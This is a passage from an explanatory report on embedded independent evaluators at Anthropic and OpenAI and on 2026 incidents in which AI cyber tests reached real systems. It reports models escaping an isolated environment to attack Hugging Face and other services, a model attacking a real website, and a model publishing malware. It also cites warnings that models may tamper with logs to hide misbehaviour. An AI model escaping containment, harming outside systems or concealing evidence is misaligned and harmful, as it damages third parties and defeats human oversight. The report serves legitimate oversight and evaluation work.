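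Anthropic started with six METR employees. According to Reuters, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The six also can't share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

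Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a cut, without revealing what was in it. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in this tier.

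Before the October arrangement, METR had worked mainly from what Anthropic sent it. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the reviewers could only ask about things they already suspected might matter, while someone with access to internal systems can come across a problem nobody mentioned.

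Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the firm they assess. But its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture shows how hard independence is in practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty, which built the ARES testing system with SecureBio, will lead Accenture's work, so the team has relevant skills, but its parent company still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

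OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. If all six work full-time, that is about 4,000 hours on one question, compared with just over 5,000 hours by all of GPT-5's external testers combined.

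*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the other assignments as narrow too. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the two are still negotiating a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work could provide some of the white-box evidence that Charnock and colleagues found missing, but it resembles contract research more than an audit.

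Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious limitation because an employee who wants to report a problem may not want the company to know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

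Apollo has some protection. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. On these terms, Apollo could produce a credible report about its own question. But thezvi points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main things an embedded evaluator could do.

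Team size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He predicts that METR's six evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They can still investigate a few serious risks properly if they are free to choose which ones, but if they report nothing about other areas, that will not show those areas are safe.

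### When a test reaches real systems

In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking skills caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face later identified about 17,600 actions by the agents, and the attack also affected accounts on four other services, according to a commentary in SC Media.

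Another group of incidents began with a mistake at Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. One of its test environments was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. OpenAI's model had been told it had no internet access. A made-up target in the exercise shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one while treating it as part of the test. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario, fixed it and notified those affected.

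The two cases call for different precautions. A checklist could have caught Irregular's mistake, because someone only had to confirm that the environment had no internet connection. No checklist can rule out a flaw that nobody knows about, so a developer needs several barriers around a capable model and monitoring that can stop the test if one fails.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs that summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from external evaluators' test environments. In one, a model published malicious software that real computers downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so developers and evaluators cannot rely on victims to report a failed test.

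Such cases are too rare to find by spot checks. If each of the three was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one. Reading all 141,000 runs at ten minutes each would take 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work for one person. If an automated reviewer flagged one run in 100, people could read the flagged runs in 235 hours, but they would miss any case the reviewer had not flagged.

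The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how unreliable automated review can be. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent two days on site at OpenAI, and six in total after later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Six eight-hour days for three people come to 144 hours, but reading just the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would take about 293 hours at a minute each.

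The team therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even a complete review of the logs is of little use if the model under test could have edited them. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and advised developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

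The number of incidents is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the 80 may include incidents far less serious than an attack on another company.

### Pauses, records and staff

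In response to its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused some of its own. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the outside tests have since resumed, with stronger test environments and new requirements for the organisations that run high-risk tests. OpenAI's 11-day pause after its own incident in September also covered evaluations of its most capable models. A pause of that length would take up more than a third of a 20-business-day window, and evaluators would lose that time unless the developer postponed the release.

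Such interruptions are harder to contain when developers share an evaluator, because a fault in its test environment can affect all of them at once, as happened at Irregular. But sharing is one of the best ways to make expert testing cheaper, since it can spread the cost of building a good environment across several developers. Developers could keep a second evaluator with separate systems ready for the most important tests, though they would have to pay for both.

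The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run. The record should include the version of the test environment, the network connections allowed, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the system, and where the evidence is stored. If an evaluator finds a fault months later, it can look up which runs were affected. The commentary also recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty system, even if the fault was discovered during someone else's test.

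Software can create most of these records automatically, so they add little work to each run. Checking the environment takes more staff time. Suppose a security engineer needs four hours to confirm that an environment is sealed and that every target belongs to the exercise. That is about 14 seconds per run for 1,000 automated runs, but 12 minutes per run for a specialist's custom test with 20 runs. The engineer also has to repeat much of the work whenever the specialist changes the set-up. Someone has to be available to stop the test if it goes wrong, including overnight if the agents keep working.

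Tighter isolation can also make a test less informative. An agent with no internet access can't look up documentation or download tools, so it may seem less capable than it would be in use. Evaluators can supply copies of the websites and software it is likely to need, but building them takes time, and a model may notice what is missing. Connecting the agent to the real internet instead can put other people's systems at risk. When Canal raised the problem of buying unpublished flaws, one frontier developer told him that its model could simply search the open internet for new ones. That would have saved the cost of buying them, but a model built to find weaknesses would have been probing systems whose owners had never agreed to a test.
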